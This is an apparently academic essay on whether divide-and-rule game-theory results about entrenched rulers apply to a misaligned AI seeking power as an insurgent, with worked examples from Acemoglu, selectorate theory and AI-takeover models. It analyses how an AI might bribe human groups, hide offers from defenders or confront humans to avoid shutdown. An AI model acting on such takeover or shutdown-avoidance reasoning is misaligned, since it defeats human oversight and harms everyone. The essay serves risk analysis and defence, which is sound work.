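# Misaligned AI as an insurgent: which divide-and-rule results survive without incumbency

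## What models of entrenched rulers assume

Divide-and-rule means keeping or winning power by treating potential opponents differently, so that they do not act together. For example, a king might exempt one province from a tax that its neighbour pays, or an employer might settle with one union and refuse to meet another. Most of political economists' mathematical models of the practice begin with a ruler already in office, whose subjects could remove him if they acted together. The models describe how he prevents them from doing so.

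Researchers who study the risks of AI worry about a different kind of actor, a misaligned AI, which is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. It need not bear anyone ill will. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think it is more likely to cause harm as a by-product, for instance by using up resources that people need. They also explain that developers could miss the problem because training rewards a system's behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. A takeover occurs when an AI gains lasting control that humans can no longer reverse.

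The theory of divide-and-rule may help explain how divisions among humans could make an AI takeover easier, but it mostly concerns incumbents, meaning the side that holds power when the game begins. An AI seeking power would start as an insurgent, the side that must win power, whether by revolt, coup or alliance. The incumbents would be its opponents, here called the defenders, meaning the people and institutions that hold power before an AI has acquired it. A theorem about rulers might therefore apply to the AI, fail for it, or describe an advantage of the defenders, depending on how much of the proof assumes that the ruler already holds office.

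### Five ideas from game theory

In game theory, a game consists of players, the moves open to each, and the payoffs from every combination of moves. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. For example, driving on the left is an equilibrium because nobody gains by switching sides when everyone else drives on the left.

An off-path threat shapes behaviour even though nobody carries it out in equilibrium. For example, a sign warning that parked cars will be towed keeps a driveway clear without any car being towed. Such a threat works only if the person making it would act on it when tested. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2025) describes an AI that can either buy a resource from humans or steal it. If punishing theft would leave the humans better off than tolerating it, the AI expects punishment and buys, so no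 punishment takes place. Otherwise, it steals.

The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a player values the next period relative to this one. Someone who values £100 next year the same as £90 today has a yearly discount factor of 0.9. When the factor is close to 1, small differences in it greatly change the value of a long stream of payments. Receiving £1 every period forever, starting now, is worth £10 to a player with a discount factor of 0.9 and £100 to a player with 0.99.

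A commitment problem arises when someone can't make a believable promise because they will later benefit from breaking it. A teenager promises to wash the family car every week if her parents pay for driving lessons, but once she has her licence, they have little left to bargain with. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) applies this idea to an AI whose power is growing. In the model, humans can halt the transition to a more capable AI after the first period. They do so if they expect the later bargain to leave them worse off than the present one, even when some division of the later gains would have been better for both sides. The AI can't bind itself in advance to that division.

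In a coordination game, each person wants to act only if enough others act too. For example, wedding guests might happily dance on a full floor but hate to dance on an empty one. Both the full floor and the empty floor are equilibria, so expectations can matter as much as preferences. Revolts have this structure. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) discusses a two-player relative, the stag hunt, as a model of relations between humans and AI. Each side can cooperate or defect, and mutual cooperation requires each to be confident that the other will cooperate.

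### What office supplies

Holding power gives the ruler in these models up to five things.

The most obvious assumption is that the ruler has revenue. Taxes keep arriving while the contest goes on, so he can pay for loyalty out of income, some of which comes from the people he is paying others to oppose. Revenue also gives him a reason for restraint. In another of Thompson's models, an AI rules humans who can neither punish it nor leave. It can seize everything now for a payoff of S, but people then stop producing and it collects a much smaller s in every later period. Alternatively, it can take a moderate tax T every period. It taxes if δ(S − s) ≥ S − T, where δ is its discount factor. If S = 10, s = 2 and T = 6, any AI with a discount factor of at least one half taxes. This is the reasoning of what Thompson calls a "rational autocrat", and it applies only to someone who already has subjects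 to tax.

Office also gives a ruler the power to punish selectively. A ruler with police, courts and tax inspectors can ruin one merchant and leave the merchant next door alone. Selectivity matters because threatening everybody would give them a common cause. And because an effective threat doesn't have to be carried out, a ruler may hold down many groups with a force that could fight only one at a time.

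These models also assume that the status quo favors the ruler, who stays in power if nobody acts. His opponents face a coordination game in which they have to find one another, agree on a plan and move together. If they fail at any step, he keeps power.

The ruler can make the last counteroffer, which is an offer to one opponent after another has proposed joint action. Suppose the north of a country proposes a joint revolt to the south. The ruler hears of the proposal and offers the south something better before it replies. Because he makes his offer last, he knows whom he has to buy off and roughly what offer he must beat. The model of kleptocracy by Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier depends on this move.

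Finally, supporters can believe a ruler's promises of future favours more readily than a challenger's. A pension or an army post pays out over years, so its holder has to think that the ruler will still be in power and still have a reason to pay. A sitting ruler has a record that people can inspect, and if he cheats one supporter he alarms the rest. This reduces the commitment problem but doesn't remove it, since many rulers have purged their allies anyway.

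These advantages depend on one another. To make a counteroffer, a ruler needs revenue now or credible promises of later favours, and a selective threat does little if the ruler may be gone by next month. Losing one advantage can therefore weaken the other four, and it is risky to assume that an actor with two of the five gets two fifths of the benefit.

### Where an AI might start

"Insurgent" covers several different positions. Rendall and colleagues describe a superintelligent system that spreads copies of itself over the internet or persuades people not to switch it off. Another system might still be running under its developer's supervision. A third might work through a human sponsor, such as a government or political faction, that expects to gain from its help. A fourth might hold delegated power inside companies, ministries or armed forces. Delegated power is authority, access or resources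 that humans have given a system to use on their behalf.

| Advantage of office | Outside its developer's control | Supervised by its developer | Working through a sponsor | Deployed inside institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Only what it can earn or take | None of its own | The sponsor's, while the alliance lasts | Budgets that humans can withdraw |
| Selective punishment | No police or courts; at most some means of doing harm | None | The sponsor's | Perhaps some, in the institution's name |
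| Status quo | Protects its survival at best | Keeps it running, but under control | Depends on the sponsor's position | May favour it, if removal is costly |
| Last counteroffer | Only if it learns of the defenders' plans in time | Unlikely | Shared with the sponsor | Possible, if plans pass through it |
| Believable favours | Weak: no record and an uncertain future | Weak | Borrowed, and the sponsor may be deceived too | Stronger for routine benefits than for promises about a new order |

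The row on the status quo requires a distinction between survival and power. If nobody hunts for a system that has escaped its developer, it keeps running, but this inertia doesn't give it power, because governments keep governing too. For a ruler, inertia protects both, so there is no need for a model of rulers to separate them.

The differences between the columns also limit historical analogies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden AI takeover with the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973. The military overthrew President Salvador Allende even though his coalition had raised its share of the congressional vote from 36 to 44 per cent six months earlier. The comparison is a useful warning that popular support may count for little once armed institutions defect. But Chile's officers already commanded the troops they used, so an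 AI deployed inside institutions might resemble them, while a copy running on stolen computing power does not.

### Models that begin after the acquisition

Formal work on conflict between humans and AI could in principle have supplied the missing theory of how an AI gets from any of these positions to control, but much of it starts after the AI has gained control. Thompson's model, for example, begins with an autocrat that already has subjects.

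Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, a preprint from January 2026, comes closer because its AI begins under human control. The AI (an artificial general intelligence, roughly as capable as people across most tasks) earns a reward of 1 each period, and humans shut it down permanently with probability p per period. If it accepts this risk, its expected reward is worth 1/(1 − δ(1 − p)), where δ is its discount factor. It can instead "confront", which means incurring a one-time cost C to remove the risk permanently, and this is worth δ/(1 − δ) − C. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a shutdown risk of 1 per cent per period, the two values are 50.25 and 99 − C, so the AI confronts whenever the cost is below 48.75 periods' worth of reward. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a risk of 10 per cent, the limit falls to about 3.7. With a discount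 factor of 0.5, the AI does not confront even if the risk is 50 per cent and confronting has no cost.

Saklakov then lets the humans choose between trusting the AI and shutting it down before it can confront them. Both sides know each other's incentives. If the AI would lose by confronting the humans, there is an equilibrium in which they trust it and it cooperates. If it would gain or break even, no peaceful equilibrium exists, because the humans see the danger and shut it down first.

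These results rest on the stated simplification that an attempted takeover always succeeds. If an attempt can fail, and failure means permanent shutdown, the AI needs about a 51 per cent chance of success in the first example above before confrontation is worthwhile, and about 58 per cent in the second, even if the attempt itself has zero cost. Whether an insurgent has such odds depends on who helps it, who stays neutral and who fights, but the model treats humans as a single player and so cannot represent divisions among them. Saklakov mentions that rival factions might compete for the AI's allegiance but leaves the subject to future work. Saklakov also acknowledges that waiting could be worthwhile if the AI's chances improved with time, as they ordinarily do for a rebel who is still recruiting.

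Mohseni's paper is a partial exception because it follows an AI from dependence on humans to independence. It includes a form of divide-and-rule that doesn't require the AI to hold office. If the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical human groups, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had with no agreement, however much the AI depends on what they supply. This result disappears if the suppliers form a coalition. However, the paper assumes the path along which the AI's capability, independence and bargaining strength rise, and derives the bargain that results at each point.

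*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) comes closest in this literature to a divide-and-rule model. The divider is a human group rather than an AI. Park and Tegmark call it the AI replacement movement, and it consists of AI companies and their backers who want to deploy systems that replace human workers. Its opponent is a "pro-human movement" of people who have lost their livelihoods to AI and people who may lose them later.

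The two movements fight a series of battles. The pro-human side has m parts and the other side has n parts, and s is the other side's total strength relative to the pro-human side's. Each battle is between one part from each side, so splitting a movement makes each of its fighters weaker. The odds of a pro-human win in any battle are n to sm. The pro-human side prevails once it is n battles ahead and loses once it is m battles behind. With n = 10 and s = 4, a united pro-human movement prevails with probability 0.60, compared with 0.39 if it splits in two and 0.08 if it splits in three. Unity is an advantage only against a strong enough adversary. At s = 1, the probability is 0.90 for a united movement and 0.96 for one split in two, because a divided movement can survive more defeats.

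Park and Tegmark then ask whether members would choose to unite. Each member loses c immediately by uniting and gains b in every later period if they win, and any member can veto the union. A member refuses if (δ/(1 − δ)) × (b/c) × (the increase in the probability of winning) is below 1. In the example with s = 4, going from two parts to one raises that probability by 0.21. A member with a discount factor of 0.9 therefore agrees if b is at least about half of c, while one with a discount factor of 0.5 agrees only if b is nearly five times c or more.

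The inequality yields five weaknesses. Myopic members discount the future heavily. Naive members underestimate what they stand to lose, and collaborationists think they would gain from the other side's victory. Defeatists refuse to unite because they believe the adversary is so strong that unity cannot help. Complacent members make the opposite error about s and refuse because they believe the adversary is too weak for unity to be necessary.

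In the formal game, the replacement movement does nothing to divide its opponents. It has a strength and a number of parts, but it makes no offers, threats or promises, and only members of the threatened side make choices. The rules still give the movement one advantage that an incumbent would have, because a single veto leaves its opponents as divided as before. Park and Tegmark discuss divisive activity outside the mathematics, citing public remarks by AI executives that could encourage each weakness in people who took them at face value. They say the remarks do not prove an intention to divide anyone.

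They also offer historical cases as preliminary support. One is Keep America Beautiful, an anti-litter group founded by packaging companies and their associates, which in their account split environmentalists between cleaning up waste and reducing it at the source. The cases are all examples of division succeeding, with no comparable set of failures, so they cannot show how often it works. The military cases are still relevant to a would-be insurgent because the attacker did the dividing. In his Italian campaign of 1796–97, Napoleon governed neither the Piedmontese nor the Austrians, but he defeated their 52,000 troops by separating them, using 38,000 soldiers he had brought with him.

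## The counteroffer that keeps a ruler in office

Joseph Mobutu ruled the Congo for 32 years and took a fortune out of it. By 1992, income per person was less than half of what it had been at independence in 1960. Only a small circle of relatives and associates gained from his rule, so almost everyone else had a reason to want him gone. In *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2003) argue that such rulers survive because they can break any alliance against them by bribing one of its members. Everyone expects this, so the alliance never forms and the ruler never has to pay the bribe.

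### The game, move by move

The model has a ruler and two groups of producers, such as farmers in the north and south of a country, who work less when taxes are higher. The ruler can tax each group at a different rate and can give money to either. He also receives rents from natural resources, and perhaps foreign aid, and he consumes whatever he doesn't give away. If the two groups agree to remove him, the country permanently becomes a democracy, in which they pay no taxes and split the resource rents equally.

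Each period has up to four moves:

1. The ruler announces taxes and transfers for each group.
2. Either group may propose to remove him. If neither does, the announced policy takes effect.
3. If one group proposes removal, the ruler makes a new offer, which he must be able to afford out of that period's revenue.
4. The other group either joins the proposer, which ends his rule, or accepts his offer, which keeps him in power.

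It is easiest to start from the last move. Suppose the north has proposed removal and the south must decide. The ruler's best reply is to tax the north at whatever rate raises the most money, exempt the south from tax, and offer the south everything he has, keeping nothing for himself that period. The south knows that this generosity will last for one period and that ordinary taxes will then return. It sides with the ruler if

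u + r + Z + F + (δ/(1 − δ)) × k ≥ (u + Z/2)/(1 − δ).

Here u is what the south earns in a period without taxes, minus the effort of working. The most tax the ruler can raise from the north is r, resource rents are Z, and foreign aid is F. The south's income in an ordinary period under the ruler is k, and the south's discount factor is δ. The left side is the value of one very good period followed by ordinary rule, and the right side is the value of permanent democracy.

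If the condition holds for both groups, neither can gain by proposing removal. The bribe is then an off-path threat.

When the condition fails at his preferred taxes, the ruler cuts them, which raises k, until the condition holds again. If necessary, he can abolish taxes and share out the rents as a democracy would. Acemoglu and colleagues mention one exception, a country that would receive more aid as a democracy than under him. Otherwise he is certain to survive, and the condition determines how much he can take.

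### A worked example

Suppose both groups have a productivity of 1 and a labour supply elasticity of 1, so a 10 per cent cut in take-home pay makes them work 10 per cent less. Without taxes, each group produces 1 unit at an effort cost of 0.5, so u = 0.5. The tax rate that raises the most revenue is 1/(1 + elasticity), or 50 per cent. At that rate, each group produces 0.5, pays 0.25 in tax and bears an effort cost of 0.125, which leaves it with 0.125. So r = 0.25 and k = 0.125. Let resource rents be 1 and aid be zero.

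Under democracy, each group receives its untaxed income of 0.5 plus half the rents, or 1.0 per period. With a discount factor of 0.4, this is worth 1.667 in total. The ruler's counteroffer gives the south 1.75 now and 0.125 in every later period, which is worth 1.833. The south would therefore accept, and the north has no reason to propose anything. The ruler taxes both groups at 50 per cent and consumes 1.5 per period.

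With a discount factor of 0.5, democracy is worth 2.0 and the counteroffer only 1.875, so the south would now join the north. To prevent this, the ruler has to cut the tax rate to about 29 per cent, which raises each group's ordinary income from 0.125 to 0.25 and lowers his own consumption to about 1.41. He has to cut taxes only when the discount factor is above about 0.46.

The example also shows that the ruler can threaten the north with selective punishment only if he normally taxes it below the highest rate he would want to impose. At a discount factor of 0.4, the north already pays that rate, so a failed proposal would not raise its tax. It stays quiet because a proposal would be futile. At 0.5, a failed proposal would raise its tax from 29 to 50 per cent for that period and halve its income.

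These figures come from the general condition above. Acemoglu and colleagues also give a shorter condition for equal groups, which appears to drop a term. It would let the ruler keep his 50 per cent tax up to a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.46. Their condition for unequal groups still contains the missing term when inequality is set to zero, so the omission looks like an algebra mistake. It is still in their 2004 journal article and in Acemoglu's (2022) lecture slides, *Political Agency Gone Wrong*. Correcting it does not change the direction of the results on aid, rents and patience.

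### What helps the ruler and what constrains him

Foreign aid helps the ruler because he can add it to the counteroffer, while the groups would lose it under democracy. With a discount factor of 0.5, aid of 0.125 per period just closes the gap between 1.875 and 2.0, so he can tax at 50 per cent again. His consumption rises from 1.41 to about 1.63, which is a larger increase than the aid itself, and neither group receives any of the aid. This result depends on the assumption that only the ruler gets the aid. Acemoglu and colleagues defend it by saying that any permanent aid can be counted as resource rents, so F, the aid in the model, need only be the extra that donors give because he is in charge.

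Larger resource rents strengthen the ruler when the groups are impatient and weaken him when they are patient. He can offer one group all the rents for one period, whereas democracy gives that group half of them in every period, so his offer is worth more only if the discount factor is below 0.5. Acemoglu and colleagues think the impatient case is more relevant. They observe that kleptocracies have often arisen in resource-rich countries such as the Congo, Sierra Leone, Liberia and Nigeria, and add that a period in the model may be longer than a year. But if those countries are the reason for choosing the impatient case, they can't also count as successful predictions of the model.

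The ruler is always weaker when his subjects are more patient, because the bribe arrives now and most of the benefits of removing him arrive later. Higher productivity can help or hurt him. A more productive south has more to gain from democracy, but a more productive north pays more tax, which the ruler can use to bribe the south. In the shorter condition, with an elasticity of 1, higher productivity in both groups weakens him if their discount factor is above 0.5. With the missing term restored, the threshold is 0.4. So unless the people are very impatient, it is easier for him to stay in power in a poor country than in a rich one, because the same minerals and aid make a larger bribe relative to what people could earn.

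The effect of inequality between the groups depends on who moves when. Suppose the north's productivity is 1.2 and the south's is 0.8, with a discount factor of 0.4. Democracy is now worth 2.033 to the north and the best counteroffer only 2.0, so the ruler has to cut the north's tax to about 43 per cent, although he can still tax the south at 50. Inequality constrains him because a more productive group costs more to buy off. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that this may be why the cattle owners of Botswana and the sugar planters of Mauritius helped to keep kleptocrats out. The paper's abstract lists greater inequality among the conditions that favour kleptocracy, but this contradicts the theorem, which the abstract's own reasoning supports.

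In a footnote, the ruler can instead wait until both groups have agreed and then choose which one to bribe. He will choose the cheaper one, so inequality now helps him. In the example he bribes the south, which values his best offer at 1.733 and democracy at only 1.367. The order of moves can therefore reverse a result even when every payoff stays the same, which matters when applying the model to a new setting.

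### Mobutu in office

Mobutu seized power in a coup in 1965, and much of what he did afterwards resembles the model. The Congo was poor, had 15 per cent of the world's copper deposits, and received foreign aid that most scholars consider crucial to his survival. It also had around 200 ethnic groups, many of them identified with a region, so he could easily reward some and punish others. No single class was strong enough to challenge him.

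Mobutu was notorious for reversing his favours. Nguza Karl-i-Bond, an opponent in the 1960s, became foreign minister in the 1970s and was sentenced to death for treason in 1977. Mobutu released him in 1979 and made him prime minister. Nguza was in exile by 1981 and ambassador to the United States by 1985. During the regime's first decade, 29 of its 212 leaders went directly from their posts to prison.

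These examples fit the general idea better than they fit the mathematics. In the model, the ruler never has to bribe or punish anyone in response to a challenge, while Mobutu did both constantly, and mostly to individuals. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that divide-and-rule is visible in most of the historical cases, and they conjecture, but don't prove, that adding uncertainty to the model would produce occasional punishments. Their other case, Rafael Trujillo's 31-year rule of the Dominican Republic, is a weaker match because he had neither great mineral wealth nor much aid. Both men stayed in power for a long time, so their cases don't show how often the strategy fails.

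### Taking away the counteroffer, then the office

The rest of this example adapts the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues, keeping its numbers but changing who holds power and who moves last. None of the results that follow appear in the paper.

In the first case, the ruler stays in office but loses his counteroffer, perhaps because the two groups can now agree in secret and remove him before he can respond. His announced policy alone then has to keep at least one group loyal. With a discount factor of 0.4, the cheapest way to do this is to exempt one group from tax and actually pay it a bribe of 0.5 every period, which makes it as well off as it would be under democracy. He can still tax the other group at 50 per cent, but his consumption falls from 1.5 to 0.75 per period. Revenue and the power to tax selectively are worth much less to him without the counteroffer.

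In the next case, the insurgent also starts out of office. The country begins as a democracy in which each group receives 1.0 per period, and the insurgent can take over if one group helps. This assumption favours the insurgent, since the ruler in the original game falls only when both groups turn against him. The helper receives its usual 1.0 during the takeover. From the next period onwards, the insurgent rules and taxes both groups at 50 per cent.

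With a discount factor of 0.4, helping is worth 1.083 and refusing 1.667. The insurgent must therefore pay the helper at least 0.583 in advance. It has no taxpayers and no mines, so the money has to come from outside. It can't easily borrow against its future revenue either, because a lender has the same reason as the helper to doubt that the insurgent will pay after winning.

The required payment also depends on whether the groups could remove the insurgent later. If so, it would face the same constraint as any other ruler in the model and would have to treat patient groups well. Otherwise, it could tax at 50 per cent forever.

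| Discount factor of the groups | Income per period of a ruler already in office | Advance payment if the groups could later remove the insurgent | Advance payment if they could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.50 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 7.88 |

Very patient groups leave a sitting ruler in power but with almost nothing to consume, and they can prevent an insurgent from taking power at all. An AI takeover is irreversible by definition, so the last column is the relevant one. A human rebel whom the groups could later overthrow would need to offer less for the same help. This assumes that the helping group understands the takeover is permanent. If it expects a temporary alliance, it would accept too little for its help.

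The insurgent faces a commitment problem unless it can bind itself to keep its promises. Suppose it could commit to exempting the helper from tax in every later period and giving it all the rents and all the tax from the other group. The helper would then receive 1.75 per period, compared with 1.0 under democracy, and would join. Any amount above 1.0 would be enough, so the insurgent could keep almost 0.75 per period for itself and pay nothing in advance.

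### When the defenders answer last

So far, the group that the insurgent did not approach has taken no action. If it can make the last counteroffer, as the ruler does in the original game, it can outbid the insurgent. It receives 1.0 per period under democracy and would receive 0.125 under an insurgent that favours its rival, so it would give up as much as 0.875 per period to prevent the takeover. That would raise its rival's income to 1.875, which is more than the insurgent's best offer of 1.75.

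The defenders win this contest even if the insurgent can bind itself completely. One group needs to pay the other only slightly more than 0.75 per period, which leaves the paying group with almost 0.25, twice what it would have under the insurgent. The defenders can outbid the insurgent because the two groups produce more when nobody taxes them. Together they get 2.0 under democracy, but only 1.875 under the insurgent's taxes. The example assumes that one group can pay the other without discouraging work, and that the group being paid believes the payments will continue after the danger has passed.

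The counteroffer also raises the price for an insurgent that can't make binding promises and must pay in advance. At a discount factor of 0.4, each group would lose 0.583 from the takeover, so the second would pay up to that amount to keep the first loyal. The insurgent then has to cover both the first group's loss and the second group's offer, which raises its payment from 0.583 to 1.167. Collecting 1.5 per period, starting in the next period, is worth 1.0 to an insurgent with the same discount factor as the groups, so it would pay 0.583 but not 1.167.

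An insurgent might still pay if it were more patient than the groups. In this example, a discount factor of about 0.44 is enough. The model allows an AI to be this patient, and Thompson's and Saklakov's models of AI takeover both let the AI's patience take almost any value. But even if patience makes the purchase worthwhile, the insurgent still has to find 1.167 before it has any revenue.

It could also try to keep its offer secret. If the defenders don't learn of the offer before the first group has committed itself, they can't answer it, and the price stays at 0.583. In the original game, the ruler always observes a proposal before the other group replies. In the real world, how much the last counteroffer helps defenders depends on how well they can discover what the insurgent is offering and to whom.

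### Bribes that rulers threaten and insurgents pay

In the first version of the example, the sitting ruler would need to offer the south a tax-free period and a transfer of about 1.083 to keep its loyalty after a challenge. The insurgent needs to pay only 0.583. But the ruler never has to pay his bribe, because nobody challenges him, while the insurgent has to pay out of its own funds. The ruler can also use the same money again next period, and it protects him against a proposal from either group.

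*Carrots, Sticks and the Multiplication Effect* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2005) explains this difference more generally. It considers someone who wants several people to comply with a demand, where each person loses C by complying. If he uses rewards, he needs at least C for each person. If he uses punishments and the people can't coordinate, enough resources to punish one of them may be enough for all. He threatens the first person, who complies, so he can use the same punishment to threaten the second. The paper's extreme case is a dictator who controls the whole world with a single bullet.

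The ruler's counteroffer rewards the group that accepts it, but it affects the other group much as a punishment would. If it deters that group from making a proposal, the ruler doesn't have to pay and still has the money. An insurgent's advance payment is an ordinary reward, spent whether or not the attempt succeeds, so the insurgent needs new money for a second attempt if the first fails.

Someone who doesn't hold office can also make effective threats. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest also discuss Julius Caesar, an invader who subdued the tribes of north-western Europe with an army much smaller than their combined forces, partly by attacking before they could organise. An insurgent that can credibly threaten each group separately might therefore avoid paying for help. But Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest assume in their model that whoever makes a threat always carries it out when someone disobeys.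 That is plausible for Caesar, who had an army, but less so for the many insurgents who don't have one. The advantage also disappears if the targets can coordinate, because together they can defy someone who has the means to punish only one of them.

Mobutu's rise provides a rough historical check, because outsiders were paying for his supporters before he formally became head of state. Robarge reports in *CIA's Covert Operations in the Congo, 1960–1968* that in 1960 the CIA gave him money, as army commander, to secure the loyalty of key officers and the support of leading legislators. Later payments helped him buy officers' allegiance with salary subsidies and equipment. The State Department's *63. Editorial Note* records him warning the agency in January 1961 that his regime would fall without financial aid for the army. These bribes were actually paid, with money that did not come from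 Congolese taxpayers.

In Robarge's account, the CIA's political programme was effectively over after Mobutu took power in 1965, as one would expect if a ruler can rely on the revenue and threats that come with office. But *573. Memorandum for the Record*, a 1968 CIA memorandum published by the State Department, describes monthly payments to him that lasted until September 1966. They were meant to help him make the gifts that army officers, politicians and provincial leaders expected. So the change from paying bribes to only threatening to pay them was neither immediate nor complete. Mobutu also commanded the army before the coup, so he is a poor stand-in for an insurgent that starts with nothing.

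### The assumptions behind the contrast

Acemoglu and colleagues treat each group as a single person. They justify this by assuming that political action takes no effort and carries no risk, and that a group's members all want the same thing, so nobody has a reason to leave it to others. Real farmers in the north might all want the ruler gone while each hopes that somebody else will take the risk of saying so.

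Adding a penalty for political action helps whoever already holds power. Suppose joining a removal lowers the south's payoff by 0.125. At a discount factor of 0.5, this reduces the value of removing the ruler from 2.0 to 1.875, and he can tax at 50 per cent again. If helping the insurgent carries the same penalty, the minimum advance payment at a discount factor of 0.4 rises from 0.583 to 0.708. The risk of prison or death could easily matter more than the taxes and transfers in the model.

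Dropping the assumption that groups are cohesive has less predictable effects. The payment of 0.583 buys an entire group, but an insurgent may need only a few people in the right positions, and they may cost far less, as the money for Mobutu's officers suggests. The defenders' counteroffer also becomes harder to organise. The second group would gain by raising 0.583 to stop the takeover, but each member would prefer the others to contribute. A government with the power to tax can compel contributions, but a loose coalition of companies, agencies or countries may be unable to.

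The model also assumes that everyone knows the payoffs and discount factors. If the ruler misjudges how patient the south is, he may offer too little and fall, or he may have to pay a bribe he only meant to threaten. An insurgent can make the same mistake, and it can't replace the money it spends.

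## Why supporters stay with the ruler they know

In the counteroffer model, both groups know that removing the ruler will bring democracy. People considering deserting a real ruler rarely know what will follow. The challenger may abandon them once he has won, or the ruler's fall may put their worst rivals in charge. Either fear can keep people loyal to a ruler who treats them badly.

### The risk of being dropped

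Selectorate theory explains loyalty by the risk that a successful challenger will drop the people who helped him. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes any political system by two numbers. S is the size of the selectorate, which is everyone who has an institutional say in choosing the leader. W is the size of the winning coalition, the smallest number of selectorate members whose support the leader needs. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members and the winning coalition a small circle of generals and officials.

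The leader can spend her budget on public goods, which benefit everyone, or on private goods, which go only to her coalition. Suppose her $1,000 budget would buy a public good worth $20 to each citizen. If her coalition has 10 members, she can give each of them $100 instead, which they prefer. If it has 100 members, she can give each only $10, so they prefer the public good. Leaders with small coalitions therefore rely on private goods.

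In each round, the leader announces what she will give her coalition, a challenger announces a rival offer to his, and the selectorate chooses between them. The challenger wins only if she keeps fewer than W supporters and he gets at least W. The winner must deliver what was offered for that round but is not bound to anything in later rounds.

Members of the selectorate also prefer some leaders to others for personal reasons, such as friendship or ideology. The sitting leader has already filled her coalition with the people who like her most. Nobody learns who suits the challenger until he takes office. He then rebuilds his coalition, and each person who helped him has only a W/S chance of being in it.

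The effect is easiest to calculate if there are only private goods and the personal preferences are very small. Suppose a challenger who spent the entire budget could pay each supporter 1 in his first period, while the leader pays each supporter g in every period. A new leader would soon face challengers too, so he would also pay g to each member of his later coalition.

A supporter who stays receives g forever, which is worth g/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. One who defects receives 1 now and a W/S chance of g in each later period, which is worth 1 + (δ/(1 − δ)) × (W/S) × g. Staying is at least as good if

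g ≥ (1 − δ)/(1 − δW/S).

| Discount factor of supporters | Leader's payment if W/S = 0.01 | If W/S = 0.1 | If W/S = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

With a discount factor of 0.8 and a W/S of 0.01, the leader keeps her coalition by paying a fifth of what the challenger offers, which leaves her four fifths of the budget. If defectors were certain of their places in the challenger's coalition, she would have to match his offer in full.

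Patient supporters help the ruler in selectorate theory but weaken him in the counteroffer model. Patient people put less weight on a one-off payment, which the challenger makes in selectorate theory and the ruler makes in the counteroffer model. An insurgent loses from its recruits' patience in both models, because it offers a quick reward to people who would have to give up a steady income.

The advantage is smaller in democracies. A leader with a large coalition relies mostly on public goods, which her supporters would receive even from a successor who dropped them from his coalition. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues report that autocrats stay in office about twice as long as democratic leaders on average. Autocrats who survive the first few years often last until old age or illness. The early years are dangerous because a new autocrat's supporters don't yet know whether he will keep them.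 In *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita find that leaders provide fewer benefits in total the longer they hold power, as one would expect if supporters need less reward to stay loyal over time.

Other political scientists dispute how well the theory fits the evidence. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* argues that the selectorate and the winning coalition are hard to identify in autocracies without effective institutions for choosing a successor, and that flawed measurements of their size cast doubt on the findings about survival. Clarke and Stone criticised some of the statistical tests in 2008, and Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accepted their objection to how control variables were handled. The formula is therefore better evidence of an incentive than of how long any particular ruler will last.

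### An AI as the untried challenger

An insurgent AI would be in the challenger's position, and it would be worse than a human challenger at attracting defectors. A human who wins office still needs W supporters, so a defector has some chance of being among them, whereas an AI that had gained lasting control might not need any supporters.

If defectors expect no later rewards from the AI, it has to offer them g/(1 − δ) at once to win them over. With a discount factor of 0.8 and a W/S of 0.01, this is only about 1% more than a human challenger would have to offer, because defectors from a narrow dictatorship already expect a human challenger to drop them. With a W/S of 0.5, it is 67% more. The prospect of being dropped by an AI therefore adds little to the loyalty of a dictator's inner circle, but a good deal to that of a broad coalition.

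The AI may also be unable to match even the ordinary challenger's offer. In selectorate theory, the challenger can promise the whole state budget and must pay it out in his first round. An AI gets the budget only by winning, and nobody can then make it keep its promise. If it had to pay in advance and could raise only half the budget from elsewhere, its offer would be 0.5, short of the 1 or more it needs.

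A misaligned AI might, however, need fewer people than a human challenger. If copies of the AI could do the work of a human coalition, it would have to break up the defenders' coalition but not assemble its own. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conjecture that a leader who could be removed this way would keep more than W supporters, so that a challenger had to win over several of them at once. Defenders could do the equivalent by requiring more people than strictly necessary to consent to any decision that could hand over control.

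### Fear of whoever comes next

People who expect nothing from a challenger may still stay loyal to a ruler because they fear what would follow his fall. *The Control of Politicians in Divided Societies* (Padró i Miquel 2007) uses this fear to explain why impoverished people in postcolonial Africa supported rulers who robbed them. For example, when Kenya's president Jomo Kenyatta, a Kikuyu, died in 1978, power passed to Daniel arap Moi, a Kalenjin, and Kalenjin replaced Kikuyu throughout the state.

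In the model, a country has two ethnic groups, A and B, and a ruler from A needs his own group's support. If A's members withdraw it, he falls, nobody pays tax for one period, and a disorderly succession begins in which B may take power. A ruler from B would treat A worse than their own ruler does. They therefore keep him as long as

what he takes from them ≤ δ × (p − q) × (value of life under A's ruler − value of life under B's).

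Here p is the chance that the group is still in power next period if it keeps its ruler, and q is the same chance if it removes him. The amount he takes is his tax minus the benefit of any government jobs or other patronage he gives back.

Rulers in the model can tax activities but not ethnic groups, so a group can avoid a discriminatory tax by switching to another activity. Coffee farmers could switch to rice, but they would lose their investment in the trees. The size of this loss limits how much more a ruler can tax the other group than his own.

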